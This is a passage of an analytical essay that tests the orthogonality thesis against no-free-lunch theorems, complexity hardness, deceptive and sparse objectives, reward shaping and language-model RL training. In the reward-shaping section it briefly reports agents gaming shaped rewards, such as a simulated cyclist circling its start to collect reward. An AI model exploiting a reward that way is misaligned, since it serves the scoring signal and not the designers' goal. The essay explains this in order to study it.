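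The energy argument also assumes that an agent must divide its resources among all tasks in advance. A planner can wait until it receives a goal and then use its computation for that one. Switch-by-switch search, for example, does no computation for objectives that never come up, and storing the method takes no more space if the number of possible objectives doubles. The argument is stronger against an agent that stores a separate skill for each task. The evidence about tasks competing for a network's capacity also concerns stored skills.

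Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to beat humans at anything humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. But the theorem applies to learning new tasks as much as to performing them, so no system can adapt well to every possible task either. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by including only tasks that have utility, and they leave the definition of utility to others. This restriction is sensible, but believers in general intelligence can adopt it too. The theorem doesn't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about how wide a range of tasks one system can cover and how much it must learn for each.

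Majumdar's theorems also rule out less than their titles suggest. To prove that generality is relative, Majumdar takes two tasks on which an agent's scores differ and sets the pass mark between them. The agent then passes if only the higher-scoring task comes up and fails if only the other does, even if the scores are 0.99 and 0.98. In another theorem, "No Distribution-Independent AGI", Majumdar proves that if any probabilities can be assigned to a finite set of tasks, the lowest average score an agent can get is its score on its worst task. An agent whose worst score is high therefore does well under any probabilities.

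Majumdar further claims that arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities of tasks can destroy generality. This is true only of an agent already at the limit of its permitted failures. If the limit is 5% and the agent fails 2% of the time, about 3% of the probability has to move to tasks it fails before the agent stops counting as general. It is still good advice to state the tasks and the budget when calling an agent general.

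### Many goals in one lawful world

A common reply to the no-free-lunch argument is that an agent needs to work in only one universe. AISafety.info makes this reply and adds that the laws of this universe provide a lot of structure to exploit. Yudkowsky gives the example that people evolved on Earth but can function on the Moon, because learning from past experience still works there.

This is a good answer to doubts about prediction, but it is incomplete for questions about goals, because the laws of nature restrict what follows from an action without restricting what an agent might want. In the formula *U(M(a))*, a lawful world gives structure to *M*, the prediction of what each action leads to, while the orthogonality thesis is about changing *U*, the objective.

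How much the world's structure helps depends partly on how many actions have the same result. Suppose the 20 switches control the lighting in a room, and only the number of switches that are on affects the brightness. There are then 21 levels of brightness, so only 2^21 (about 2.1 million) objectives score each level 0 or 1, compared with 2^1,048,576 that score each setting 0 or 1. An agent that knows how the switches are wired can try one setting for each level and find the best brightness within 21 trials for every such objective, even if the scores follow no pattern. An agent that doesn't know this may waste trials on settings that produce the same brightness.

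The theorem doesn't apply to this set of objectives, because shuffling the scores among settings would give different scores to settings that produce the same brightness. It still applies to the order in which the agent tries the 21 levels. If all 2.1 million objectives are equally likely and the agent learns about them only from trials, no order is better than any other.

Suppose instead that every setting produces a different result, and that every assignment of scores to results is equally likely. The theorem would then apply in full, and knowing the laws of this world would not help a black-box search. So a defender of general planners has to assume something about the goals as well as assuming that the world is lawful.

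The assumptions are easy to defend for the paperclip maximiser. Many ways of running a factory produce the same number of paperclips, and a plan that yields slightly fewer is only slightly worse. The agent also knows its own goal, so its search is not black-box.

### Which reading of the thesis the theorem affects

The theorem compares the performance of a single search across many objectives. It doesn't show that any objective is bad for every search, since for any objective, some search happens to start with the best option. The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim that *each goal has some efficient agent*. But the existence of these searches isn't evidence for the claim, because a search that happens to start in the right place simply has the answer built in.

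The theorem does show that one agent using black-box search could not pursue every goal efficiently, if "every goal" includes every possible assignment of scores. This would be a problem for Armstrong's oracle, or for any other argument that relies on one planner for all goals, if the argument needed patternless goals. It is much less of a problem for the strong orthogonality thesis, which, as Yudkowsky words it, allows a goal to be hard in itself. A patternless goal that no agent has advance information about is hard for every agent, so it is not a counterexample.

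Any difficulty the theorem creates also applies equally to good and terrible goals, such as promoting human happiness and maximizing paperclips, because swapping the scores of good and bad outcomes turns one objective into another that counts equally in the average. The theorem therefore doesn't support the hope that highly intelligent agents would be unable to pursue terrible goals.

### The assumption about which goals will come up

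The objection establishes only that an efficient planner has to rely on assumptions about its objectives. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defends one such assumption for machine learning, which is that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have biases suited to it.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept this but object that it appeals to past success, which can't justify the assumption by itself. Their example is an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is that it returns every number unchanged, so 0 for 0. But a cubic formula, with arithmetic that wraps around after 18, fits the same three points and returns 9 for 0. The three points aren't enough to determine which is right, and adding a record of earlier functions wouldn't change that.

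A predictor biased toward short programs can let those programs use all the information already available. Another predictor can provably do much better only if its code contains additional information about the data. This guarantee is strong, but it assumes unlimited computing power and covers only prediction.

For planners, the assumption is probably safest for goals similar to ones people already pursue. Making paperclips is ordinary manufacturing on a larger scale, so a planner that can run many kinds of factory should handle it. Experience gives less reason to expect planners to be efficient at goals unlike any that engineers or evolution have dealt with, even if those goals are easy to state.

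*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting in their current form, since nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments. But it asks whether a more restrictive theorem might be true, under which performing well would be very hard even in most environments. To count against a general planner, such a theorem would have to cover goals that an agent can state briefly and fully understand. Some such goals are hard for every known method, because an agent can know exactly what counts as success without being able to feasibly compute how to achieve it.

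## Goals that no agent can pursue efficiently

An agent that can read its objective has an advantage over one that sees only scores, because it can reason about how the scores are determined. Suppose the objective on the 20-switch board is a list of 20 statements, each of the form "an odd number of switches 2, 7 and 11 are on". A setting scores 1 if every statement is true and 0 otherwise. If no statement follows from the others or contradicts them, exactly one setting scores 1, and a black-box search needs about 524,000 trials on average to find it. An agent that reads the list can combine statements to eliminate one switch at a time, as in school algebra, and find the setting in about 8,000 elementary steps. With 60 switches and 60 statements, the calculation takes about 220,000 steps, while the black-box search needs more than 500 quadrillion trials on average.

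The shortcut depends on the kind of statement, and some objectives have no known shortcut.

### Lists of conditions

If the statements instead have the form "switch 2 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 11 is on", the problem becomes 3-SAT. An agent can still check a setting easily by going down the list, but finding one that works is much harder. Adding two odd-number statements always gives another simple statement about odd or even numbers, but combining two either-or conditions can give a longer condition, and the number of these longer conditions can grow exponentially. No known method finds a satisfying setting in polynomial time for every list that has one.

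P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfying a list of conditions is NP-hard. So no polynomial-time method for this problem exists if P and NP are different, but nobody has proved that they are.

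That question was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He believes that P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a human or a machine. Recent AI results, including the new algorithms for 3-SAT, have not settled it. Eisele (2026) recounts in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in November 2026 a research version of Anthropic's Claude proved that VP and VNP differ. These classes are the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, and concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to calculate certain formulas.

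If P differs from NP, no method is fast on every list, but many lists are easy. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

### Cryptographic hashes

The cryptographic hash function SHA-512 scrambles an input of any length into a string of 512 bits. Suppose a setting of a board with 512 switches scores 1 if its SHA-512 hash is all zeros. The rule for calculating the hash is public, and a computer can apply it almost instantly. But the designers of SHA-512 intended that nobody could find an input with a given hash any faster than by guessing, which would take about 10^154 guesses.

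NP-hardness concerns only a problem's worst cases, but cryptographers need a problem that is hard in nearly every case. No one has proved that any hash function is that hard to break. A proof that P differs from NP would not be enough, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy in typical ones. A fast enough method for 3-SAT would break the hash, however, because a programmer can write the whole calculation as a list of either-or conditions.

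Cryptographers also rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In September 2026, two engineers working with AI coding agents raised the record for public challenge numbers from 829 bits to 862, and then to 896 (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). They did so by running known methods faster on graphics processors. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judges that 2048-bit numbers are still out of reach for conventional computers.

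### Programs that may never halt, and contradictions

For some objectives, no general method works, however much time it has. Suppose a setting scores 1 if its first switch correctly shows whether a computer program *Q* will ever halt ("on" if it halts, "off" if it runs forever). Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no method gives the right answer for every program.

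If a planner always set the switch correctly, someone could write a program *Q* that runs this planner on the objective about *Q* itself. *Q* would then run forever if the planner turned the switch on, and halt if the planner turned it off. The planner would be wrong about *Q*, so no planner can always set the switch correctly. This proof does not depend on P differing from NP or on any other conjecture.

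For any one program, however, either an agent that always turns the switch on or an agent that always turns it off is right. That agent succeeds only because it has the answer built in, as a device could for a single list of 3-SAT conditions. The hardness results apply to working out an answer from a description of the objective, which a planner must do if it accepts new objectives.

An objective can also contradict itself. If it requires the number of switches that are on to be both even and odd, every setting scores 0. An agent that only needs the highest available score can pick any setting, since they all tie, but no setting achieves the goal. A contradiction in a long list of either-or conditions can be harder to notice, and an agent may use up all its time looking for a setting that does not exist.

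### Whether these goals contradict the orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky gives two examples of goals that no agent could achieve. One is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digital description of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. The other is to make the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. He points out that people couldn't do either even if aliens offered to pay them. Since an agent would fail whether it wanted the outcome for its own sake or only wanted the payment, its failure is not a counterexample to the strong orthogonality thesis.

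A critic could object that this reply makes the thesis empty. Whenever an agent fails at a goal, a defender could say that the goal must have been intractable, so no failure would count as evidence against the thesis.

Yudkowsky avoids this by including in a goal's difficulty only the search for external actions that achieve the external goal. So if an agent has special trouble working out how to keep itself wanting paperclips, or how to build a successor that wants them too, that contradicts the thesis. He writes that the thesis is meant to be "empirically-true-in-practice", not true because of a convenient definition.

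His rule makes it possible, at least in principle, to test the strong thesis by comparing an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake with an equally well-equipped agent that makes them for pay. Both have to find actions that produce paperclips, so the difficulty of that search cancels out. If every possible agent of the first kind did worse, the strong thesis would be false.

At least one serious hypothesis, if true, would mean that no agent can pursue certain goals efficiently. Yudkowsky reports, with some caution about the wording, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave significant probability to the hypothesis that only some tractable goals can remain stable when a powerful but limited AI reflects on itself. For example, an AI that retrains parts of itself might be able to check the results properly only if its goal is a direct function of its sensory data. It could then make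 diamonds for pay but could not keep wanting diamonds for their own sake. Christiano did not think this was the most likely possibility, but it would contradict the thesis that search can be efficient for every goal, so that thesis is not empty.

The objection that the strong thesis is empty therefore fails, but the rule also shows that the thesis implies little about search. The thesis could be true even if an agent had to start from nothing each time its goal changed, because the paid agent would have to start from nothing too.

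Intractable goals do not count against a planner with a replaceable objective either, since the best specialist also fails at them. A more serious problem for such a planner is a goal that is tractable only for an agent that notices something about it. The statement "an odd number of switches 2, 7 and 11 are on" is equivalent to four either-or conditions:

- 2 is on, or 7 is on, or 11 is on.
- 2 is on, or 7 is off, or 11 is off.
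- 2 is off, or 7 is on, or 11 is off.
- 2 is off, or 7 is off, or 11 is on.

An agent could therefore receive the first objective in this section as a list of 80 conditions. If it recognizes the pattern, it can finish quickly by using algebra. General solvers that work only by combining either-or conditions can take exponential time on large lists of this kind. The conditions are the same in both cases, so the extra time comes from the method, not the goal.

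### Settling for less than the best outcome

Many goals do not require the best possible outcome. An all-or-nothing goal gives credit only for complete success, while a graded goal gives more credit for better outcomes. Finding the best outcome for a graded goal can be NP-hard even when a good outcome is easy to find.

Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in the blocks world, a standard test problem for planning programs. An agent has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given arrangement, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack to the table or onto another stack. The table has room for all the blocks. When Gupta and Nau asked several prominent planning researchers how hard this was, some thought it was obviously easy and others thought it was obviously difficult.

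But a plan at most twice as long as the shortest is easy to find. The agent moves every misplaced block to the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, is in the wrong place. Every plan must move each misplaced block at least once, and this plan moves none more than twice.

For example, suppose that block A is on C and block B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. The simple plan takes four moves, because it puts both A and B on the table first. The shortest plan takes three, moving A to the table, B onto C, and then A onto D. Neither A nor B can go straight to its destination at first, because each is in the other's way. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. In a large problem, moving one block to the table may break several deadlocks, and finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because it requires choosing the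 smallest set of blocks that breaks them all.

An agent can usually do better than the simple plan. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992), Gupta and Nau describe a method that moves blocks directly to their final positions and puts a block on the table only when no such move is possible. For any problem without deadlocks, it finds the shortest plan in time that grows no faster than the cube of the problem's size. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux later made near-optimal methods fast enough to handle 10,000 blocks in a second, and found that the resulting plans were on average much less than twice as long as the shortest.

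Accepting a longer plan does not help when even the shortest plan is too long to carry out. Gupta and Nau note that this can happen if the blocks have different sizes, no block may rest on a smaller one, and the table has limited space. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is an example. With three pegs and 64 discs, the shortest plan has about 18 quintillion moves. A short program can list them, but at one move per second they would take more than 580 billion years to carry out.

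How much an agent gains from aiming lower also depends on the goal. A list of 3-SAT conditions becomes a graded goal if the score is the number of conditions met. Each condition fails in one of the eight combinations of its three switches, so a random setting meets seven eighths of the conditions on average, or 70 out of 80. An agent can guarantee at least 70 by setting the switches one at a time, each to the position that leaves the higher average score. But Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even on lists where some setting meets every condition.

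Even the halting problem allows some success. An agent could run *Q* for a day, turn the switch on if *Q* halts, and leave it off otherwise. It would be wrong only about programs that halt after more than a day.

Scores on the hash objective improve much more slowly. If the score is the number of leading zero bits in the hash, the best of a million guesses scores about 20, and the best of a billion scores about 30. Each additional zero doubles the expected number of guesses, and as far as anyone knows, the scores of earlier guesses don't help in choosing which setting to try next.

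## Goals that give a search no guidance or false guidance

A black-box search improves only by comparing scores. On the counting objective, every flip raises or lowers the score, so each flip gives one bit of information, which is enough to show which way one switch should be set.

In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, only one of 1,048,576 settings scores 1. A flip almost never changes the score, so there is no reason to keep it or undo it. Identifying the right setting takes 20 bits of information, and the first trial yields about 0.00002 bits, so finding it takes about 524,000 trials on average.

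The difficulty comes from how the objective scores the other settings. If each setting's score were the number of its switches that matched the rewarded setting, the switch-by-switch method would find that setting in 21 trials.

A needle-in-a-haystack objective is as hard for a specialized search as for a general one, unless the person who built the specialized search already knew where the needle was. The objectives that matter more here are those where a general search fails but a search that makes one modest assumption succeeds.

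### Rewards at the end of a long sequence

A reward is sparse if an agent receives it only after many correct actions. The standard example is a combination lock, in which the agent must choose the right action at each of *H* steps and gets a reward only at the end. With two actions per step, random choices succeed with probability 1/2^*H*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) concludes that a learner that doesn't adapt how it explores needs on the order of 2^*H* attempts. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a lock with 100 steps and ten actions per step, which random choices open with probability 10^(−100).

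An agent can usually see where its actions have taken it, as well as the final reward. If it saw only the reward, a 20-step lock with two actions would be the same problem as the needle on the switchboard. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the example of a diver who descends through a grid of *N* rows, moving left or right at each row, and reaches a chest in the far corner only by going right every time. The diver moves by pressing one of two buttons, and the button for "right" varies from square to square. Random pressing reaches the chest with a probability of (1/2)^*N*, or about one in a million for 20 rows. But the diver sees which way each press led, so one press is enough to learn a square's buttons. A diver who always heads for the corner and remembers the buttons needs (*N* + 1)/2 attempts on average, which is 10.5 for 20 rows.

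This works because there are over a million sequences of presses but only 400 squares. The paper points out that always heading for the corner is a strategy specific to this problem. A general explorer would have to keep track of which places it had reached and try to reach others.

*PC-PG* (2020) tested a method of that kind on a harder lock. The agent enters one of two chains, one ending in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. Each correct step carries a penalty of 1/*H*, while a wrong step carries no penalty but leads to a dead end. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, solved the lock with two steps but none of the longer ones, because it learned to avoid the small penalties by going straight to a dead end. A method that gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar observations found the larger reward in about half of its runs. The paper's own method, PC-PG, maintains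 a set of behaviours that together cover the states reached so far, and it succeeded in every run at every length tested. A generic search can therefore overcome sparse rewards, at least when the agent can recognise where it is and there aren't too many places it could be.

### Scores that point away from the best setting

The small costs in that lock are an example of deception, because they lead a step-by-step learner away from the prize. David Goldberg, a pioneer of evolutionary algorithms, studied the problem in the 1980s using what became known as trap functions. *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering* (2007) gives a version for five switches:

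| Switches on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the 20-switch board is divided into four such groups and their scores are added. The best setting has every switch on and scores 20. Turning a switch off raises the score unless every switch in its group is on, so the switch-by-switch method usually ends with everything off and a score of 16. For a group to end fully on, it must either start that way or start with only one switch off, and that switch must be the first in the group to be tested. The chance of this is 1/16 per group and 1 in 65,536 for all four. The method is therefore slightly less likely to find the best setting than 21 random guesses, which have a chance of about 1 in 50,000.

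A random setting of this board scores 6.75 on average, so the search still does well to reach 16 out of 20 in 21 trials. Deception is disastrous only when the missed outcome is much better than the one the search finds.

An agent that knows which switches belong together can avoid the trap. It tries all 32 settings of one group while holding the other 15 switches fixed, keeps the best setting, and then does the same for the next group. This takes at most 4 × 32 = 128 trials.

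Suppose the agent knows that there are four groups of five but not which switches belong to which. If it starts with every switch off, each switch it turns on lowers the score by exactly one point until some group is complete, so the scores don't reveal the groups before then. The agent can try every set of five switches. A complete group gives a score of 17, and any other set gives 11. There are 15,504 sets, so this takes over a hundred times as many trials as when the agent knows the groups, but far fewer than trying all 1,048,576 settings.

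An algorithm can also learn the groups as it searches. *iBOA* (Pelikan, Sastry and Goldberg, 2008) describes one that compares good settings with bad ones and builds a statistical model of which switches depend on one another. This helps with traps because a group scores well when its switches are all on or all off, so switches in the same group tend to match in good settings.

Dividing the board into groups makes the search efficient only if the groups are small. In *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, Qiao (2024) proved upper bounds, up to constant factors, on the number of trials needed to solve *m* traps of *k* switches each. A method that flips switches at random and keeps improvements needs at most (*mk*)^*k* ln *m* trials on average, since it has to flip a whole group at once to escape a trap. A method that starts with the correct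 groups and recombines parts of different settings very probably needs at most *m*³2^*k*. Even this bound doubles with every switch added to each group. If one trap covers all 20 switches, dividing the board no longer helps, and a black-box search has to find a single best setting while the other scores lead away from it.

Whether an objective is deceptive also depends on the moves available to the search. With a move that flips all 20 switches at once, a search stuck with every switch off would go from 16 to 20 in one step. But that move is useless on most other objectives, and there are 1,048,575 combinations of switches to flip. A search that tried them all would be exhaustive. Choosing a few of them amounts to an assumption about the objective, even if the search never uses the objective to make its moves.

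### Searching for new outcomes instead of higher scores

If scores can mislead, a search might do better by ignoring them. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selected networks, altered them and tested the results. One version favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal. Another, called novelty search, favoured those whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had. A third selected networks at random.

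| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends lie close to the goal, and the real route first leads away from it. Rewarding closeness to the goal therefore worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search was faster even in the medium maze, where both methods always succeeded. It needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search that rewarded closeness needed about 56,000.

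Novelty search did not reward robots for getting closer to the goal, but its designers chose what counted as new. They compared robots by where they finished, a natural choice when the task is to reach a place. When they instead compared robots only by distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. With the outer walls removed, a robot could keep finishing somewhere new by wandering into empty space, which gave the search no information about the maze.

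The search still worked when the number of possible behaviours was vast. Lehman and Stanley also recorded 200 points along each robot's path instead of just the last one, and found no significant loss of performance. They attribute this to the evolutionary algorithm, which starts with small networks and adds connections gradually, so it tends to find simple behaviours before chaotic ones.

Nothing in this procedure depends on where the goal is, so the same search would work for any destination in the maze. On the hard maze, it was also far more efficient than the search that used the goal. These results are encouraging for general search, but the procedure would help little with a goal unrelated to the robot's position, such as running its motors quietly.

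Lehman and Stanley later helped develop Go-Explore, which applied related ideas to video games. Its best-known test was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player needs precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards, according to *Go-Explore* (2019). A standard tree-search planner scored 0 on the game.

In *First return, then explore* (2020; published in *Nature* in 2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue that earlier methods explored poorly for two reasons. The methods lost track of promising places, and they took random actions while returning to a place, so they often failed to reach it. The researchers' algorithm, Go-Explore, stores each new kind of situation with the actions that led to it. It repeatedly picks a stored situation, returns to it exactly by restoring the game's saved state, and only then explores with random actions. Afterwards, it trains a player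 on the best routes so that those routes still work when the game is less predictable.

To decide which situations are new, the basic version shrinks the screen image until similar scenes look the same. It averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. Another version replaced the image with the player's room and coordinates, the level, and the keys collected. It averaged 1,731,645 points, more than the human record of 1.2 million. This information indicated which differences between situations mattered, though not how to score, and it raised the average score about 40-fold.

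Go-Explore also learned to put an object on a chosen shelf with a simulated robot arm, succeeding in 99% of trials, even though the only reward was for finishing the task. PPO received no reward in a billion frames of training on the same task. A major limitation is that the real world can't be restored to a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to travel back to the stored situations.

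### Guidance that a designer adds

Reward shaping, another remedy for sparse rewards, adds intermediate ones, but these can badly mislead the agent. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gains 3 for every step toward it. A step forward followed by a step back then earns a net 1 point, so the agent can score higher by repeating the two steps forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a real case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

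Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* then earns an additional reward of

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards for each step of delay. In the example above, with no discounting, a step back now takes away the 3 points that the step forward earned. More generally, the bonuses along any route cancel except at its two ends. After *T* steps, their discounted total is

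$$\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is 0, this equals −Φ(*s*₀), which is the same for every route from the same start, so the bonuses do not change the ranking of routes. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change which behaviour is best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential-based reward shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but the agent may still take a long time to find it. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a potential based on distance to the goal would keep the correct route optimal but still lead early attempts into the dead ends.

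Speed depends on how much information the potential contains about the goal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, the total reward an agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible. With that potential, the agent only has to choose an action that looks best immediately. But anyone who could write down this function would already have solved the problem. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding these bonuses has the same effect on several learning algorithms as starting them with better estimates of how good each action is. On the needle board, the number of switches that match the needle would be an excellent potential, but only someone who knew the needle could calculate it.

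Shaping therefore moves part of the search to the designer, and the designer may have to repeat the work for each new goal.

### When a language model fails every attempt

Developers now face the same problem when they train language models on mathematics and programming. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

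$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here *r_i* is 1 if attempt *i* is correct and 0 if not, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt more likely if *A_i* is positive and less likely if it is negative. With two correct attempts out of eight, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight fail, every *A_i* is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same is true of three related methods, including the one it proposes.

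Goals often give a search no guidance. In *GHPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model failed 52% of the problems in a training set. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the task was far too hard for the model and the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps.

A model can fail several times in a row at a problem it is able to solve. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight attempts will all fail about two thirds of the time, but *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates that at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Failures can also depend on the limit on answer length. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) reduced the share of problems that were hard for one model from 33.1% to 10.6%.

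*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested training methods on a task at which a small language model never succeeded. The model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. Prakash and Buvanesh tried a basic method similar to GRPO and three others meant to cope with scarce rewards, including two that score individual steps. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. Step scores are meant to give partial credit, but one of the methods calculates them by letting the model continue from each step and counting how often it succeeds, so every step scores zero if the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated the scores using stronger models that could often do the task. This produced many non-zero scores, but the model still learned nothing useful, probably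 because the stronger models worked too differently from the one in training.

The model did learn to solve the original task with the basic method when half of its training problems were easier ones, with five branches of five nodes. The easier problems had to require the right skills, however. When they had only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop, and when the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Neither habit helped with the original task. Mixing all the difficulty levels also worked, and no one had to pick the right one. This evidence comes from a single artificial task for which simpler versions are easy to generate.

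Another approach is to show the model part of a solution. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, took 2,000 competition problems and found 147 that a small model failed 64 times out of 64. After 1,200 steps of ordinary training on the whole set, the model still failed more than three quarters of the 147 in every one of eight attempts. Hints from a stronger model changed the picture even before training:

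| Share of the stronger model's solution shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

Zhu and Han then trained the small model on 128 of these problems, showing it less of the solution as it improved. They tested it without hints on 22 other problems that it had originally failed 64 times out of 64. It was correct in 31.8% of its attempts, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training on all 2,000 problems. Go-Explore used a similar method, starting its player near the end of a known route and gradually moving the start back. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a large commercial model with a similar schedule of shrinking hints.

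Like a good potential, these hints contain information about the answer, which someone must already have. Zhu and Han discarded 11 of the 147 problems because the stronger model failed them too. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) adds the objection that a model trained on hints never has to come up with them itself, and proposes giving credit for solving smaller problems whose answers a program can check.

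Encouraging variety does much less. In *POPE* (2026), the share of problems left unsolved after eight attempts was about the same with incentives for less predictable word choices as with ordinary training. Longer training on hard problems helps somewhat. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) trained a model only on hard problems for 2,048 steps, and the share of initially unsolved problems that it could solve within 128 attempts rose steadily, though it lost the ability to solve some easy problems. The gains presumably came from rare successes, since groups in which every attempt fails contribute nothing to training.

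A learner can sometimes produce its own stepping stones. Suppose a long problem consists of ten blocks and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, but a single block once in ten. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves that, for a class of step-by-step computations, a model without a teacher can raise its chance of solving the full problem from exponentially small to a constant by training on such blocks first. The proof requires each block to be a valid short problem with a checkable answer, much as each group of switches in the trap example has its own best setting.

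## How general planners derive guidance from the problem description

In most cases so far, a search got its guidance from a designer's hints, a stronger model's solutions or an assumption about which outcomes counted as different. An agent that accepts any goal would need to produce its own guidance whenever the goal changed. Modern planning programs do this by analysing a written description of the problem, although for decades many researchers doubted that such a general method could be powerful.

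### Generality and power in early AI

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal. The program could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but a person had to specify which actions reduced which differences, and it never handled large practical problems.

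By 1969, Newell had concluded that methods lose power as they become more general. A method can exploit any condition in a problem's statement, but it can't rely on that condition if it must also work without it. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1970) quote this view and support it with their experience of DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks up a chemical sample and records the masses of the fragments.

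DENDRAL's most general method generated every plausible molecule with the right atoms, predicted the fragments of each and compared them with the data. This could in principle work for any molecule in the program's range, but there were too many candidates and each prediction took too long. So for particular families of molecules, the team added rules that used clues in the data to rule out most candidates before the search began. For one family, they estimated that the specialised methods were up to 30,000 times faster than the general ones. The program performed at an expert level on some families, even compared with the best human chemists, but no better than a novice on most of chemistry.

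Feigenbaum later identified the published version, *On Generality of Problem Solving* (1971), as the first paper to state the lesson that "knowledge is power". The factor of 30,000 is a large overhead of generality, though it doesn't include the work of the people who wrote the rules. But Newell's explanation also suggests that a general program might find and exploit useful conditions itself if they are in the problem's statement.

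### What a planning problem contains

A planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true, such as "the van is at depot A", and the goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before an agent can take it, and effects, facts that it makes true or false. A domain is a set of action types, such as those for making deliveries. Problems in the same domain can have different objects, initial states and goals. A domain-independent planner is a program that takes any problem described this way and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

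Hoffmann (2005), in *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works*, gives a small delivery problem. A van and parcel 1 are at depot A, parcel 2 is at depot B, and the goal is to swap the parcels. There are three types of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the other depot | The van is at this depot | The van is at the other depot | The van is at this depot |
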